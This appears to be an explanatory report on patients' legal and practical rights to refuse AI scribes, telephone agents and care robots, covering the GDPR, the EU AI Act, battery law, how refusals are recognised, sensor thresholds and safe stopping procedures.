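Most machine care falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a doctor considers a program's suggested diagnosis and then makes up her own mind, the decision isn't solely automated. An AI scribe that drafts a note or a robot that lifts a resident doesn't usually make this kind of decision. A token human signature isn't enough to avoid Article 22, because European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and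 competence to change the result.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may extend the article further. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced scores that lenders used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a program that scores patients' urgency might be making the decision if nurses almost always follow it. This is an inference from a credit case, and a hospital could answer that its nurses exercise clinical judgment in a way that loan officers don't.

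In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, the legal scholar Hannah van Kolfschooten starts from the ruling and asks whether Article 22 can give patients a right to refuse automated medical decisions. Patients' rights have not traditionally included this right, and other scholars have criticized the article as ineffective in practice. Van Kolfschooten proposes interpreting Article 22 to fit health care and strengthen patients' rights. She is arguing for how courts should read the law, so a patient can't yet count on winning a case with her interpretation.

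For a patient who objects to an AI scribe, Article 21 of the GDPR may be more useful. Public hospitals often rely on public task rather than consent as their legal basis for processing data. A patient may then object for reasons related to her situation, and the hospital must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. A man who is afraid to discuss his HIV status in front of a recorder has a good case, since the doctor can write the note by hand. The same right exists in the UK, where National Health Service bodies commonly rely on the public-task basis.

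### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not give patients a right to refuse AI. It mostly regulates the companies that make AI systems and the organizations that use them. Since August 2, 2026, companies whose AI systems interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An AI agent that answers the phone at a Paris clinic must therefore disclose that it is AI, but the act does not entitle the caller to speak to a receptionist instead.

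The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions made with high-risk AI. The right covers systems on a particular list, which includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or decides who is eligible for public health services. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device.

The act originally set August 2026 as the start date of the high-risk rules for the systems on the list, and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A hospital should check the dates in the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, because older guides may give the old ones. Postponement doesn't affect refusal, since neither the original act nor the proposal includes a right to refuse.

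### A regulator's rule on scribes in Australia

Professional regulators can require more than legislation does. Ahpra, the agency that regulates Australia's health practitioners, tells them to obtain informed consent before using an AI scribe and ideally to note the patient's answer in the record, partly because recording a private conversation without consent can be a crime in some Australian states. Ahpra can apply practitioners' existing duties here without a new AI law. A patient whose doctor ignored her refusal could complain to the regulator, although a complaint is more likely to lead to action against the doctor than to compensation.

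### When the machine touches the patient

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, the law of battery protects patients who refuse to be touched by a robot. Battery is the intentional touching of a person, directly or indirectly (with an object, for example), without consent or another legal justification. A robot can't commit battery, but an aide who starts a lifting robot on a woman who has said no intends the contact, and the aide and the care home could both be liable. If the robot hit her because of a faulty sensor, her claim would instead be for negligence or a defective product.

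Battery does not require an injury, and good intentions are no defense. In 2002 an English court heard the case of Ms B, who was paralyzed from the neck down and wanted her hospital to turn off her ventilator. The court found that she had capacity and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully by keeping it on. A competent adult's right to refuse a machine that keeps her alive also covers less critical ones, such as a robot that moves her to a chair.

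The case is harder when a resident agreed to be lifted but did not know that a robot would do it. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient consented to surgery by one doctor, but that doctor's colleagues operated instead. The state's supreme court held that operating without the patient's consent to the substitution was battery, even if the surgeons operated well. A resident who had agreed to be lifted by two aides could make a similar argument about a robot. The care home would reply that the robot is equipment, like a hoist, and that she accepted it by letting staff fasten the straps. It is unclear which side would win, but staff can avoid the dispute by telling residents that a robot will lift them when asking for consent.

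The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for patients who lack capacity, but neither exception lets staff ignore a valid earlier refusal. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman who carried a card refusing transfusions on religious grounds. The transfusion may well have saved her life, but the court upheld an award of $20,000 for battery. A clear note in a resident's file that she refuses the lifting robot could have similar force if she later becomes too ill to speak.

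Battery law covers only touching, so it doesn't help someone who objects to a bed sensor or to software that reads her scan. It also forbids the unwanted lift but doesn't require anyone to provide a different one. To get two aides, the resident would have to rely on her contract, on care standards or on disability law, which has helped some deaf patients given faulty video interpreting. The Council of Europe's nonbinding Recommendation 2102 would support her argument. Damages for battery may also be tiny when there is no physical harm, as with the £100 Ms B received.

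The table compares these rules as of early December 2026. "Right to a human" means a right to have a person do the work, make the decision or answer the patient.

| Jurisdiction | Kind of machine care | Notice | Consent | Right to a human | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Louisiana:** Act 649 | AI scribe | Spoken, before recording | No | No | Licensing board; no damages without gross negligence or willful misconduct |
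| **Rhode Island:** scribe law | AI scribe | Yes, at no set time | No | No, but the provider must check the note | None in the section itself |
| **Colorado and Maine:** therapy laws | AI that records or transcribes therapy | Written | Yes | Therapeutic decisions stay with a professional | Complaint to the licensing board |
| **Rhode Island:** therapy law | AI in recorded therapy; summaries differ on ordinary scribes | Written | Written | Therapeutic decisions stay with a professional | Investigation by the state health office |
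| **Alabama and Minnesota;** Colorado and Georgia from 2027 | Insurers' AI | Varies | No | Human review before a denial | Appeal, or complaint to the state regulator |
| **California:** AB 3030 | AI messages about a patient's health that no clinician has reviewed | Yes | No | Instructions for reaching a person | Enforcement by state regulators |
| **California:** AB 1979, from 2027 | AI that informs care or does licensed work | No | No | AI may not do licensed work alone | Medical boards; court orders in some cases |
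| **California:** recording law | AI scribe | Needed for consent | From everyone in the conversation | No | Lawsuit, $5,000 per violation |
| **EU:** GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Yes | Usually explicit, for health data | Usually, on request | Data protection authority, courts, compensation |
| **EU:** AI Act | Software that talks with patients | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | Complaint to a national authority |
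| **Australia:** Ahpra guidance | AI scribe | Yes | Informed consent | No | Complaint to the regulator |
| **Common-law countries:** battery | Robots that touch | Needed for valid consent | Yes, with exceptions for emergencies and incapacity | No, only a right not to be touched | Damages or a court order |

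## Recognizing a refusal

Battery law, recording law and a care home's own policy protect a patient only once someone notices that she is refusing. An aide who has dressed the same woman for two years may recognize a refusal from her face, but an automated telephone agent or a lifting robot responds only to the signals its designers built it to detect. People often refuse without saying "no", the most obvious of those signals.

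### How people say no

Conversation analysts study recorded talk in enough detail to time pauses in tenths of a second. *Just Say No* (Kitzinger and Frith, 1999), a paper on how young women refuse sex, summarizes what this research has found about refusals in general. People usually accept an invitation at once, sometimes before the other person has finished speaking. A refusal tends to come after a pause and a preface such as "well", and to include a reason and an appreciative remark that softens it. The person usually says they can't accept, which is more polite than saying they don't want to.

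In one of Kitzinger and Frith's examples, someone offers to teach an acquaintance programming, and the acquaintance answers, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved". The first speaker replies that programming is really interesting. People don't try to persuade someone who has already agreed, so the first speaker clearly understood the answer as a refusal. Kitzinger and Frith conclude that a listener who claims to have missed such an ordinary refusal is making excuses. By the same reasoning, a company whose telephone agent recognizes only the word "no" as a refusal can't fairly blame its callers for being unclear.

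Patients often avoid saying no to doctors. *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment* reports that patients at first accepted 24% of general practitioners' (GPs') recommendations and resisted 67%. Nearly three-quarters of this resistance was passive, which in such studies usually means silence or a weak reply. Patients therefore neither agreed nor objected to about half of all the recommendations. A telephone agent that took anything short of an objection as a yes would have counted about three times as many acceptances as patients actually gave.

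However, a patient who holds back agreement may not be refusing. *Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters*, a review of 28 publications, found that some patients were waiting until they understood what the doctor was proposing, or until they were sure the doctor had finished. Silence also means little unless a reply is due. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients don't have to respond to a diagnosis, so an "uh huh" at that point isn't resistance. Similarly, a caller's silence after an agent reads out the clinic's opening hours is no evidence of her wishes, but silence after it asks whether to book the appointment is a reason to check.

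Even an explicit refusal can sound hesitant. Albury, Webb and colleagues, in *What happens when patients say "no" to offers of referral*, analyzed 226 recordings from a British trial in which GPs offered patients a free weight-loss program. They found 26 explicit refusals, including "Um no, not really". In 12 of these, the GP responded with more information about the benefits of losing weight. This did not lead patients to accept, but it lengthened the consultations and annoyed some patients, and one man told his doctor that the subject made him angry. Refusals of an AI scribe may cause less friction, because weight is an unusually touchy topic, but a system should still count "not really" as a no.

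### What a telephone agent can conclude from an answer

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) propose a useful way to sort these signals in *When Exceptions are the Norm*. The paper draws on American law to work out what consent between people and robots should involve, and reports no experiments. They distinguish cues that grant consent, deny it, withhold it for now, revoke it, or make it conditional. A diner who covers a glass and says "not yet" is withholding consent to more wine, and the waiter may come back later. They add that the robot must also work out which action the cue is about.

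Suppose a clinic's telephone agent tells a caller that it is automated and offers to book her scan and ask about her pain. The table gives a reasonable interpretation of several answers she might give, although nobody has tested these interpretations as a set.

| What the caller says or does | What it supports | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop", or "I don't want to talk to a machine" | A refusal of the agent, with no need for more evidence | Whether she still wants the scan |
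| "Can I speak to someone?" | A refusal of the agent, phrased politely as a question | Whether she would use the agent if the wait for a person were long |
| "No, not really", when it asks about her pain | A refusal of the questions | Whether the agent may still book the scan |
| "Only if you're not recording this" | A refusal unless the clinic can meet the condition | Whether she would accept a written note |
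| "Not now, there's someone at the door" | A refusal for the moment | Whether the visitor is real or a polite excuse |
| "Well… my daughter usually does this for me" | Probably a refusal, since it has both a preface and a reason | Whether she wants her daughter to join the call |
| "Are you a real person?" | Weak evidence of a refusal | Whether she objects or is only curious |
| A quiet "mm" or "okay" after a proposal | Withheld or reluctant agreement | Whether she has understood the proposal |
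| Silence after a question | Very little by itself | Whether she is unwilling, hard of hearing or looking for a pen |
| "Uh huh" while the agent gives information | Only that she is listening | Everything else |
| "Yes, go ahead" | Consent to what the agent has just proposed | Whether she would agree to anything further |

The difficult answers are in the middle of the table, and language models can get these wrong. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that many models interpret words literally when the real meaning depends on context. An agent that takes "Can I speak to someone?" literally could answer "yes" and carry on with its script.

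The risk is greater where people consider a direct refusal rude. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of four models in four South Asian languages, found that the models took indirect requests and soft refusals literally. A Tamil host who asks a departing guest what the rush is is urging the guest to stay, but the models interpreted the question as being about a real emergency. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found a similar reliance on literal meaning when Korean speakers made requests indirectly. Newer models may do better than those in the 2025 studies, but the South Asian results date from September 2026. A clinic should therefore test its agent in every language its patients speak.

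These studies used written language. If a telephone agent first turns speech into text, the transcript may leave out the pause or the faint tone that marked the answer as a refusal.

There seems to be no published test of whether software recognizes indirect refusals by people with speech impairments. The usual timing cues could easily mislead it. A man with Parkinson's disease may need three seconds to begin saying yes, and someone who types into a speech-generating device will answer almost every question late. A delay is informative only if it is longer than usual for that caller. It would be safer to offer every caller a signal that doesn't depend on speech, such as a key that always brings a person to the phone.

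### Refusing with the body

Staff who wash and dress people with advanced dementia often have to recognize a refusal from movements. Researchers have a standard way of recording these movements, the Resistiveness to Care Scale. As *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* describes it, an observer looks for 13 behaviors:

- **Moving away or closing up:** turning away, pulling away, clenching the mouth, or adducting, which means drawing the arms or legs in toward the body.
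- **Using force:** pushing away, pushing and pulling, grabbing an object, grabbing a person, and hitting or kicking.
- **Using the voice:** saying no, crying, threatening, and screaming or yelling.

According to *Reducing care-resistant behaviors during oral hygiene in persons with dementia*, the observer rates how long each behavior lasts, from 0 for none to 4 for more than two minutes, and whether it is mild, moderate or extreme. The maximum total is therefore 156 (13 behaviors × 4 × 3). In the original test of 68 people and 311 observations, the scale's kappa values ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

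This is encouraging for robot designers, because software has a better chance of learning to detect a behavior if trained people agree on when it happens. But the total score would be a bad rule for deciding when a robot should stop. A woman who quietly says "no" once scores only 1 out of 156, although she has clearly refused. The score also depends on how long she resists, so a robot that waited to measure it would be ignoring her refusal. The robot should pause when it detects any one of the 13 behaviors.

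The scale can also miss people who have given up. A resident who goes limp and stares at the wall while the straps go on may score zero, and a lifting robot that measures only force would detect no resistance.

Researchers increasingly treat resistance as an expression of distress and unmet needs, a shift that Ertle, Mast and colleagues (2021) describe in *Person-Centered Assessment of Behavior Changes in People With Dementia*, though the scale's name suggests a problem for caregivers to reduce. Other research has linked resistance to the quality of care interactions, a connection that McPherson, Resnick and Galik (2021) examined in *The Influence of Staff-Resident Interactions on Resistiveness to Care Behavior*, using data on 794 people in assisted living. If a resident pushes an aide away because the aide is rushing her, the push is useful information about the care, and a push against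 a robot deserves the same attention.

### Checking willingness again and again

Researchers who want to include people with dementia in their studies often use process consent, a method that the nursing scholar Jan Dewing developed. *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia* describes its five steps: researchers learn about the person's life and get permission to approach them, assess their capacity, seek their initial consent, keep checking that they are still willing, and give feedback afterwards. According to *Living restricted lives*, the first steps include learning how the person usually shows consent and what they look like when they are well or unhappy.

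Staff could use the same method for a lifting robot. Before the first lift, a resident's niece might tell them that the resident hums when she is content and picks at her sleeve when she isn't. They would then watch her as the sling goes on, when the motor starts, and when her weight leaves the bed, and stop if she starts picking at her sleeve. They would also tell the next shift what they saw and begin again the following morning, because she may accept the lift one day and refuse it the next. Sensors could help staff monitor her, but only people who know her can explain what her behavior means.

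The method also works for residents who can't give formal consent. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, a study of monitoring technology in care homes, used it because staff and relatives said the vast majority of residents lacked the capacity to consent. The researcher first asked a consultee, usually a relative, whether the resident might be interested in taking part.

A relative's consent doesn't cancel the resident's own dissent. Lacking capacity doesn't make a person any less frightened. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, which criticizes the idea of consent as a single authorization, argues that decisions made with diminished autonomy still deserve moral respect. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review of studies that used wearable devices, warns that overriding people's wishes can also cause agitation.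 It quotes one study in which anxiety about being watched led to the "disablement or destruction of equipment". If a man pulls off a sensor three nights in a row, staff hardly need a capacity assessment to tell that he doesn't want it.

Repeated checking can turn into pressure. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) quotes a caregiver who said that staff "always try to motivate the residents at least twice". Asking again can be good care when a tired resident turns down a therapy session she usually enjoys. It would be a bad habit to program into a robot, because a robot doesn't get tired or embarrassed and could repeat its offer all day. A second offer is easier to justify if something has changed since the first, such as the time of day or how much pain the resident is in.

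### When the distress comes from pain or fear

Signs with several possible causes are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a woman with a healing hip cries out as a robot lifts her. She may be refusing the robot, her hip may hurt no matter who or what moves her, or she may be afraid of falling.

The standard scales can't fully separate these causes. Crying counts as resistance on the Resistiveness to Care Scale and as a sign of pain on the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale (PAINAD). On PAINAD, an observer gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, negative sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be consoled. A total of 1 to 3 suggests mild pain, 4 to 6 moderate pain and 7 to 10 severe pain. *Nurturing Attentiveness*, a video study of personal care for people with advanced dementia, recorded refusals, anxiety and physical discomfort separately. It would be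 good for care homes to do the same, although they may need to record one cry under all three.

The robot should pause lifting a woman whether she is refusing it or in pain, but the cause affects what staff should do next. If they mistake a refusal for pain, they may give her a painkiller and strap her back into a machine she hates. If they mistake pain for a refusal, they may fail to examine her hip, take away a robot she likes, and lift her by hand, which hurts just as much.

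Timing is probably the best clue. If she becomes upset when the robot enters the room, before anything has touched her, her hip is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If she cries out whenever her leg bends past a certain point, pain is more likely. Staff can also compare lifts that have to happen anyway. If she cries out in eight of ten robot lifts and seven of ten lifts by hand, the robot is probably not the main problem. If she cries out in eight of ten robot lifts but only one of ten by hand, the robot probably is the main problem, although the sling may be hurting her in a way that the aides' hands don't.

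Fear of the robot is a reason for refusing it, not an alternative explanation, so a resident who pushes it away because it scares her has refused it. Her fear may fade after she has watched the robot lift someone else, so staff can offer it again later. If they can't tell whether she is in pain or refusing, they should check for pain and care for her without the robot in the meantime.

### What robots can sense so far

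Most robots in care homes do little or no physical handling, according to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026). The evidence on how robots detect resistance therefore comes mainly from small experiments.

Hugging robots offer the clearest example, because almost everyone ends a hug the same way. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes HuggieBot 2.0, a human-sized robot with padded arms and an inflated chest. A sensor in the back of the chest measures air pressure 45 times a second. When the person lets go, the pressure falls almost to its starting level and the robot opens its arms. It also releases anyone who pushes back against its arms with a torque above 20 newton-meters, so a person can get free by leaning back.

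In the experiment, 32 people exchanged more than 850 hugs with the robot. In some hugs it ignored these signals and let go one second after its arms had closed. Seventeen participants said they preferred to end the hug themselves, and some complained that the timed hugs were too short, though their ratings did not differ significantly. In an earlier study of 30 people, Block and Kuchenbecker's *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs*, users liked the robot to let go as soon as they were ready. The two studies suggest that people mind both being held too long and being let go too soon, so stopping early also fails someone who likes the machine.

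But Block and colleagues had advertised the experiment as a study of a hugging robot, and they acknowledge that no participant refused a hug. The robot could tell when willing people wanted a hug to end, but the experiment didn't test whether it could recognize someone who never wanted one.

Feeding is harder, because a person who wants the next bite may still be chewing the last one. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a contact microphone on the wearer's throat to detect head movements, chewing and talking. Software uses these signals to estimate how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot moves the food forward if the estimate is below a threshold and stops if it is above. Users can adjust the threshold to change how early the robot moves the food forward.

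The researchers trained the software on data from 14 people without motor impairments. They measured its accuracy on the six who had controlled the robot themselves, leaving each person's data out of the training before testing on that person. With the best threshold for each person, the software's choice to move or stop matched the person's own choice 70% of the time. A robot that always moved forward would have matched 40% of the time, which implies that one that never moved would have matched about 60%. Using the sensors was therefore only about ten percentage points better than never moving.

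Users still liked the system. In a second experiment, 13 of 15 participants without impairments preferred it to a robot that fed them every 45 seconds and to one that waited for them to open their mouths. Two people with motor impairments then tried it at home. One, a woman with multiple sclerosis, thought it timed her bites much better than her caregivers, who sometimes offer her food while she is talking. She chose the most assertive setting, while the other, a man with a spinal cord injury, chose the least assertive.

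The system detects whether someone is ready for food, not whether they want it. One participant described refusing a bite by talking, chewing or "pretending to chew". For the home trials, the researchers made the robot finish its movement once the food was within 5 centimeters of the person's mouth, because some people had stopped it by accident when they opened their mouths. As a result, chewing, talking or turning the head no longer stopped the robot just when many people would want it to. Sarathy and colleagues argue that a robot needs a way to interrupt even its automatic movements when consent changes. A feeding robot could meet that standard by ignoring an opening mouth during the last few centimeters but still responding to a turned head.

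Dressing robots mostly rely on force sensing. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025) programmed a robot arm to pull a sleeve over a person's arm and pause if the force exceeded 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.5 kilograms. The robot then asked through a chatbot whether the person wanted to free the garment or end the task. In 12 trials with deliberate snags, the force passed the limit or came close to it 31 times. The participants resolved 25 of these snags and chose to end the task in the other six. In three trials without these controls, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons before the participants hit the emergency stop.

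In one logged snag, the robot paused about five milliseconds after the force crossed the limit. But the force had passed 15 newtons, which the system classed as a possible snag, seven and a half seconds earlier, and the robot had kept pulling. If the resistance had come from a woman trying to get her arm back, the robot would have pulled against her for all that time.

The system also treats strong resistance as a sign of a caught sleeve, so it asks about the garment rather than the person's wishes. Users could report pain or tell it to stop only by typing, which is awkward with one arm in a sleeve and impossible for many people who need help to dress. The only participants were two healthy people from the research group. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can detect resistance and ask about it, but not that it can recognize a refusal.

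Some people resist without meaning to. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) tested a dressing robot with large arm movements that imitated tremor, changes of posture and spasticity (involuntary muscle tightening). People who move this way need a robot that doesn't stop at every jerk. But a resident who pulls her arm away to refuse may make a similar movement, and the better a robot is at continuing through such movements, the more likely it is to dress her against her will. Designers should test the robot both with people who can't keep still and with people who are trying to make it stop.

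*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a study with five participants per task, describes robots for feeding and preparing meals that make an emergency stop when the force passes a set limit. This protects people from injury, but a frail woman whose strongest push falls below the limit can't stop the robot by pushing it away.

### How sure a machine needs to be

Sensors can be wrong about whether a patient is refusing, so a designer has to decide how likely a refusal must be before the machine reacts. The machine can carry on after the patient has refused (a missed refusal) or stop when the patient has not refused (a needless withdrawal). C_m denotes the harm from a missed refusal, and C_n the harm from a needless withdrawal.

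If the probability of a refusal is p, carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_m, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_n. Stopping is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when

p > C_n / (C_n + C_m).

Suppose we divide a resident's robot lifts into ten-second stretches, and she is refusing in 4% of them. A sensor detects stiffening in 60% of those stretches and in 5% of the others. These figures are made up to illustrate the calculation. In 1,000 stretches, she refuses in 40, and the sensor detects stiffening in 24 of those and in 48 of the other 960. So when the sensor detects stiffening, the chance that she is refusing is 24 out of 72, or one third.

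If a missed refusal is 19 times as bad as a needless pause, pausing is justified whenever the probability of refusal is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If ending the session needlessly is as bad as missing a refusal, because the resident stays in bed and has to wait for two aides, ending it is better than carrying on only when the probability is above 19 / (19 + 19), or 50%. At a probability of one third, the robot should therefore pause and ask, although a designer who considered only whether a refusal was more likely than not would let it continue.

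The table compares four policies over the same 1,000 stretches. It assumes that a pause prevents the harm of a missed refusal, which is true only if the resident can answer or someone is there to interpret her reaction.

| Policy | Needless stops | Missed refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 40 | 760 |
| Pause when the sensor detects stiffening | 48 | 16 | 352 |
| End the session when the sensor detects stiffening | 48 | 16 | 1,216 |
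| Pause in every stretch | 960 | 0 | 960 |

Pausing on the signal is clearly the best of the four policies, even though two-thirds of the pauses are needless. Ending the session on the same signal is worse than having no sensor. Because a needless pause does little harm, a machine can pause on weak evidence without constantly abandoning people who want its help. Pausing still misses 16 of 40 refusals, so residents also need a stop button or an agreed gesture, and an aide nearby.

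After the pause, the resident's response to being asked whether to continue changes the probability that she is refusing. Suppose she says nothing. If people who are refusing stay silent half the time and willing people a fifth of the time, her silence raises that probability from 33% to 56%, which is enough to justify ending the session. A lifting robot shouldn't need this calculation, because the opt-in rule proposed earlier for such robots requires a yes before they resume. The calculation is more useful for a telephone agent that has to decide whether a silent caller wants a person.

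The result also depends on what staff already know. If the resident refused the robot yesterday, staff might put the chance of a refusal at 30% in each stretch today. Stiffening would raise it to 84%. Even without stiffening it would be about 15%, well above the 5% threshold, so someone should ask her before the robot starts. For a resident who has used the robot happily for a year, the starting figure might be 0.4%, and stiffening would raise it only to 4.6%. That is below the threshold, so the robot would continue, although it would be wise to have an aide check on her.

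A person's ordinary movements matter just as much. If a man's spasticity sets off the sensor in 30% of the stretches when he isn't refusing, a signal means only a 7.7% chance of a refusal. That chance is still high enough to justify a pause, so the robot would stop 312 times in 1,000 stretches, and he would probably give up on it. The sensor needs to learn how he normally moves and respond when he moves differently. Staff should record his normal movements when they are sure he is willing, or the software may learn to treat his refusals as normal.

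Several signals can be combined, but they may not be independent. If stiffening and a grimace each had the error rates above and occurred independently, seeing both would raise the chance of a refusal from 4% to 86%. But a jolt of pain can cause both at once, so the second sign may add little to the first. A system that treated them as independent would then greatly overestimate the chance of a refusal.

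Nobody can measure exactly how much harm a needless pause or a missed refusal does, and people disagree about it. A man who uses a machine to go to the toilet alone may hate needless pauses, because each one could mean calling the night aide. If the harm of a pause is 5 for him instead of 1, the threshold rises from 5% to about 21%. For a woman whom staff once held down and washed, the harm of a missed refusal might be 99, lowering the threshold to 1%. Where possible, the person receiving the care should choose the setting, as the users of the feeding robot did. The manufacturer shouldn't choose it alone, since it may want its robot to finish as many tasks as possible.

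The formula is only for unclear signals. If a resident says "stop", the robot should stop moving her as soon as it safely can, whatever values someone has entered in the formula. Otherwise a manager who was short of aides could set the penalty for a needless stop so high that the robot would keep moving her despite almost any objection.

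## Answering a refusal, stopping safely and handing over to a person

A telephone agent can stop talking as soon as a caller refuses it, but a robot that is lifting a patient must set her down safely before it stops. In both cases, a person then has to take over work that the staff had expected the machine to do.

The table sets out a seven-step procedure. Safety comes before explanation because a patient can hardly weigh the risks of a manual lift while she is hanging in a sling. The steps are a practical proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

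| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledge | The machine confirms in a few words that it is stopping | It treats the refusal as a misunderstanding and repeats its question | Patients repeat themselves, raise their voices or hang up |
| 2. Make safe | The robot brings the patient to a position she can stay in; the agent leaves no half-made booking | It freezes, or finishes the task and counts that as stopping | Patients stranded in slings, or "stopped" tasks that the log shows as complete |
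| 3. Say what refusal may cost | The patient hears one short statement | She hears a sales pitch, or nothing | Many refusers give in straight afterward, or are surprised by the wait |
| 4. Offer a person | The patient learns who will help and how soon | She has to guess the right phrase to get a person | Callers press keys at random |
| 5. Transfer with context | The person taking over already knows what she needs | She has to start again | She gives her date of birth twice |
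| 6. Record the preference | Staff note which machine she refused, and for what | The note sits where the next shift won't look | She refuses the same robot the next morning |
| 7. Don't ask again at every visit | Staff ask again only when there is a reason | Each visit brings a new offer | A "yes" after many refusals, with nothing else changed |

A telephone agent should offer callers the chance to speak to a person at the start of every call, since it will miss many who are unhappy but don't ask for one. In *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a study of calls to a clinical voice agent, five models working from transcripts each detected only 3 or 4 of 39 frustrated one-word replies.

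### Stopping a robot that is holding someone

Engineers divide stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. If someone presses the emergency stop during a lift, the brakes should hold the resident where she is, but the motors can't lower her, so an aide has to bring her down by hand or restart the machine.

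A refusal should therefore trigger a separate command that keeps the power on and brings the patient to a safe state. Here, a safe state means that the patient is in a position they can stay in without the machine until a person arrives, and that the machine can't restart by itself.

IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that the 2025 industrial robot standards include a "normal stop" that should not unintentionally release the load, partly to keep workers from misusing the emergency stop. Part 1 of those standards, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, but a normal stop would suit them well too. If the emergency stop is the only way to refuse a lift, residents will press it and end up stranded.

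If a resident refuses during a lift, the robot should first hold still for a second or two so that an aide can check that no arm or tube has caught. It should then lower her to the nearest surface that will support her. She is safe when her full weight rests on a bed or chair and the straps are slack. Lowering her 40 centimeters to a mattress at 5 centimeters a second takes eight seconds.

If a patient refuses while a robot is moving her from bed to chair and she is still over the bed, the robot should lower her back onto the bed. A manufacturer that counts completed transfers may be tempted to always define the chair as the safe place. The log should record where she was when she refused and where she ended up, because otherwise nobody can tell a safe stop from a completed transfer. The robot also keeps touching her after she has refused. This is justified only because letting go would be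 worse, so the robot should not do anything else on the way down, such as correct her posture.

A lifting robot's motor or battery may fail while it is lowering a patient. Ordinary patient hoists commonly have a manual way to lower the person. A lifting robot needs one too, and an aide who has practiced using it.

If a patient refuses a bite from a feeding robot while the spoon is still on its way, the robot should stop the spoon and move it back from her face. If the spoon is already in her mouth, pulling it out could hurt her teeth or lips, so the arm should go slack enough for her to push it away, and should move back once she opens her mouth. The feeding robot WAFFLE would not meet this standard, because in its home trials it completed the last 5 centimeters of its approach even if the person turned away.

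If a patient still has food in her mouth when the robot moves the spoon away, she could choke. She should stay upright, and someone should watch her, until she has swallowed the food or spat it out.

**Washing.** The robot can turn off the water and move its arm away within seconds, but that leaves a naked, soapy woman on a shower chair, where she may get cold or slip. It can't rinse her, because she has just refused that. The best it can do is keep the chair's brakes on, leave a dry towel within her reach and call an aide. She can safely wait only a few minutes, so a washing robot shouldn't start unless an aide can arrive within that time.

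ISO 13482, the main international standard for such machines, gives limited help. Its first edition, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014, distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers when it detects a hazard. Both are responses to danger. If a resident is frightened in a sling that is working perfectly, the safety system has no hazard to detect.

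A second edition had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the new edition takes account of physical contact between people and robots but isn't intended for medical applications. A 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), also set no requirements for transporting people. A lifting robot could therefore fall outside the new edition because it is a medical device or because it carries someone. A care home shouldn't take a certificate as proof that the robot can put a person down on request. It could ask the supplier to demonstrate this with a volunteer in the sling who refuses before the lift, when just off the mattress, and halfway to the chair.

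### Informed refusal and the Truman case

The leading American case on informed refusal concerns a Pap smear, a test for early signs of cervical cancer. Rena Truman saw Claude Thomas, a family doctor in California, for six years. He testified that he had often told her she needed the test. He also testified that she had refused it at least twice because of the cost, even though he offered to defer payment. He never specifically explained the risk of going without it, and his records mentioned no recommendation. In October 1969 another doctor found a tumor too advanced for surgery. She died in July 1970, at 30, and her two children sued.

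In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that if a patient is about to decline a test, even a risk-free one, the doctor must tell her the material risks of going without it. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would consider it significant and it isn't commonly known. Thomas, the doctor, had argued that a patient who rejects a doctor's advice should ask about the consequences herself. "We are not enforcers, we are advisors," he testified. The majority disagreed because patients who refuse a test know no more about medicine than patients who accept it.

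The court reversed a verdict in Thomas's favor because the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on this duty, but it didn't find him liable. To win at the retrial, the children would still have had to show that their mother would have taken the test in time if she had known the risk. The court also rejected an instruction that would have made a doctor liable simply for not performing the test, reasoning that the decision belongs to the patient. The ruling therefore protects a patient's right to refuse as well as the right to a warning.

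The dissenting judges feared that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people. Later decisions limited the duty. In *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), the California Court of Appeal found no duty to disclose where the doctor had not proposed any therapy. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the California Supreme Court declined to require doctors to volunteer statistics on life expectancy.

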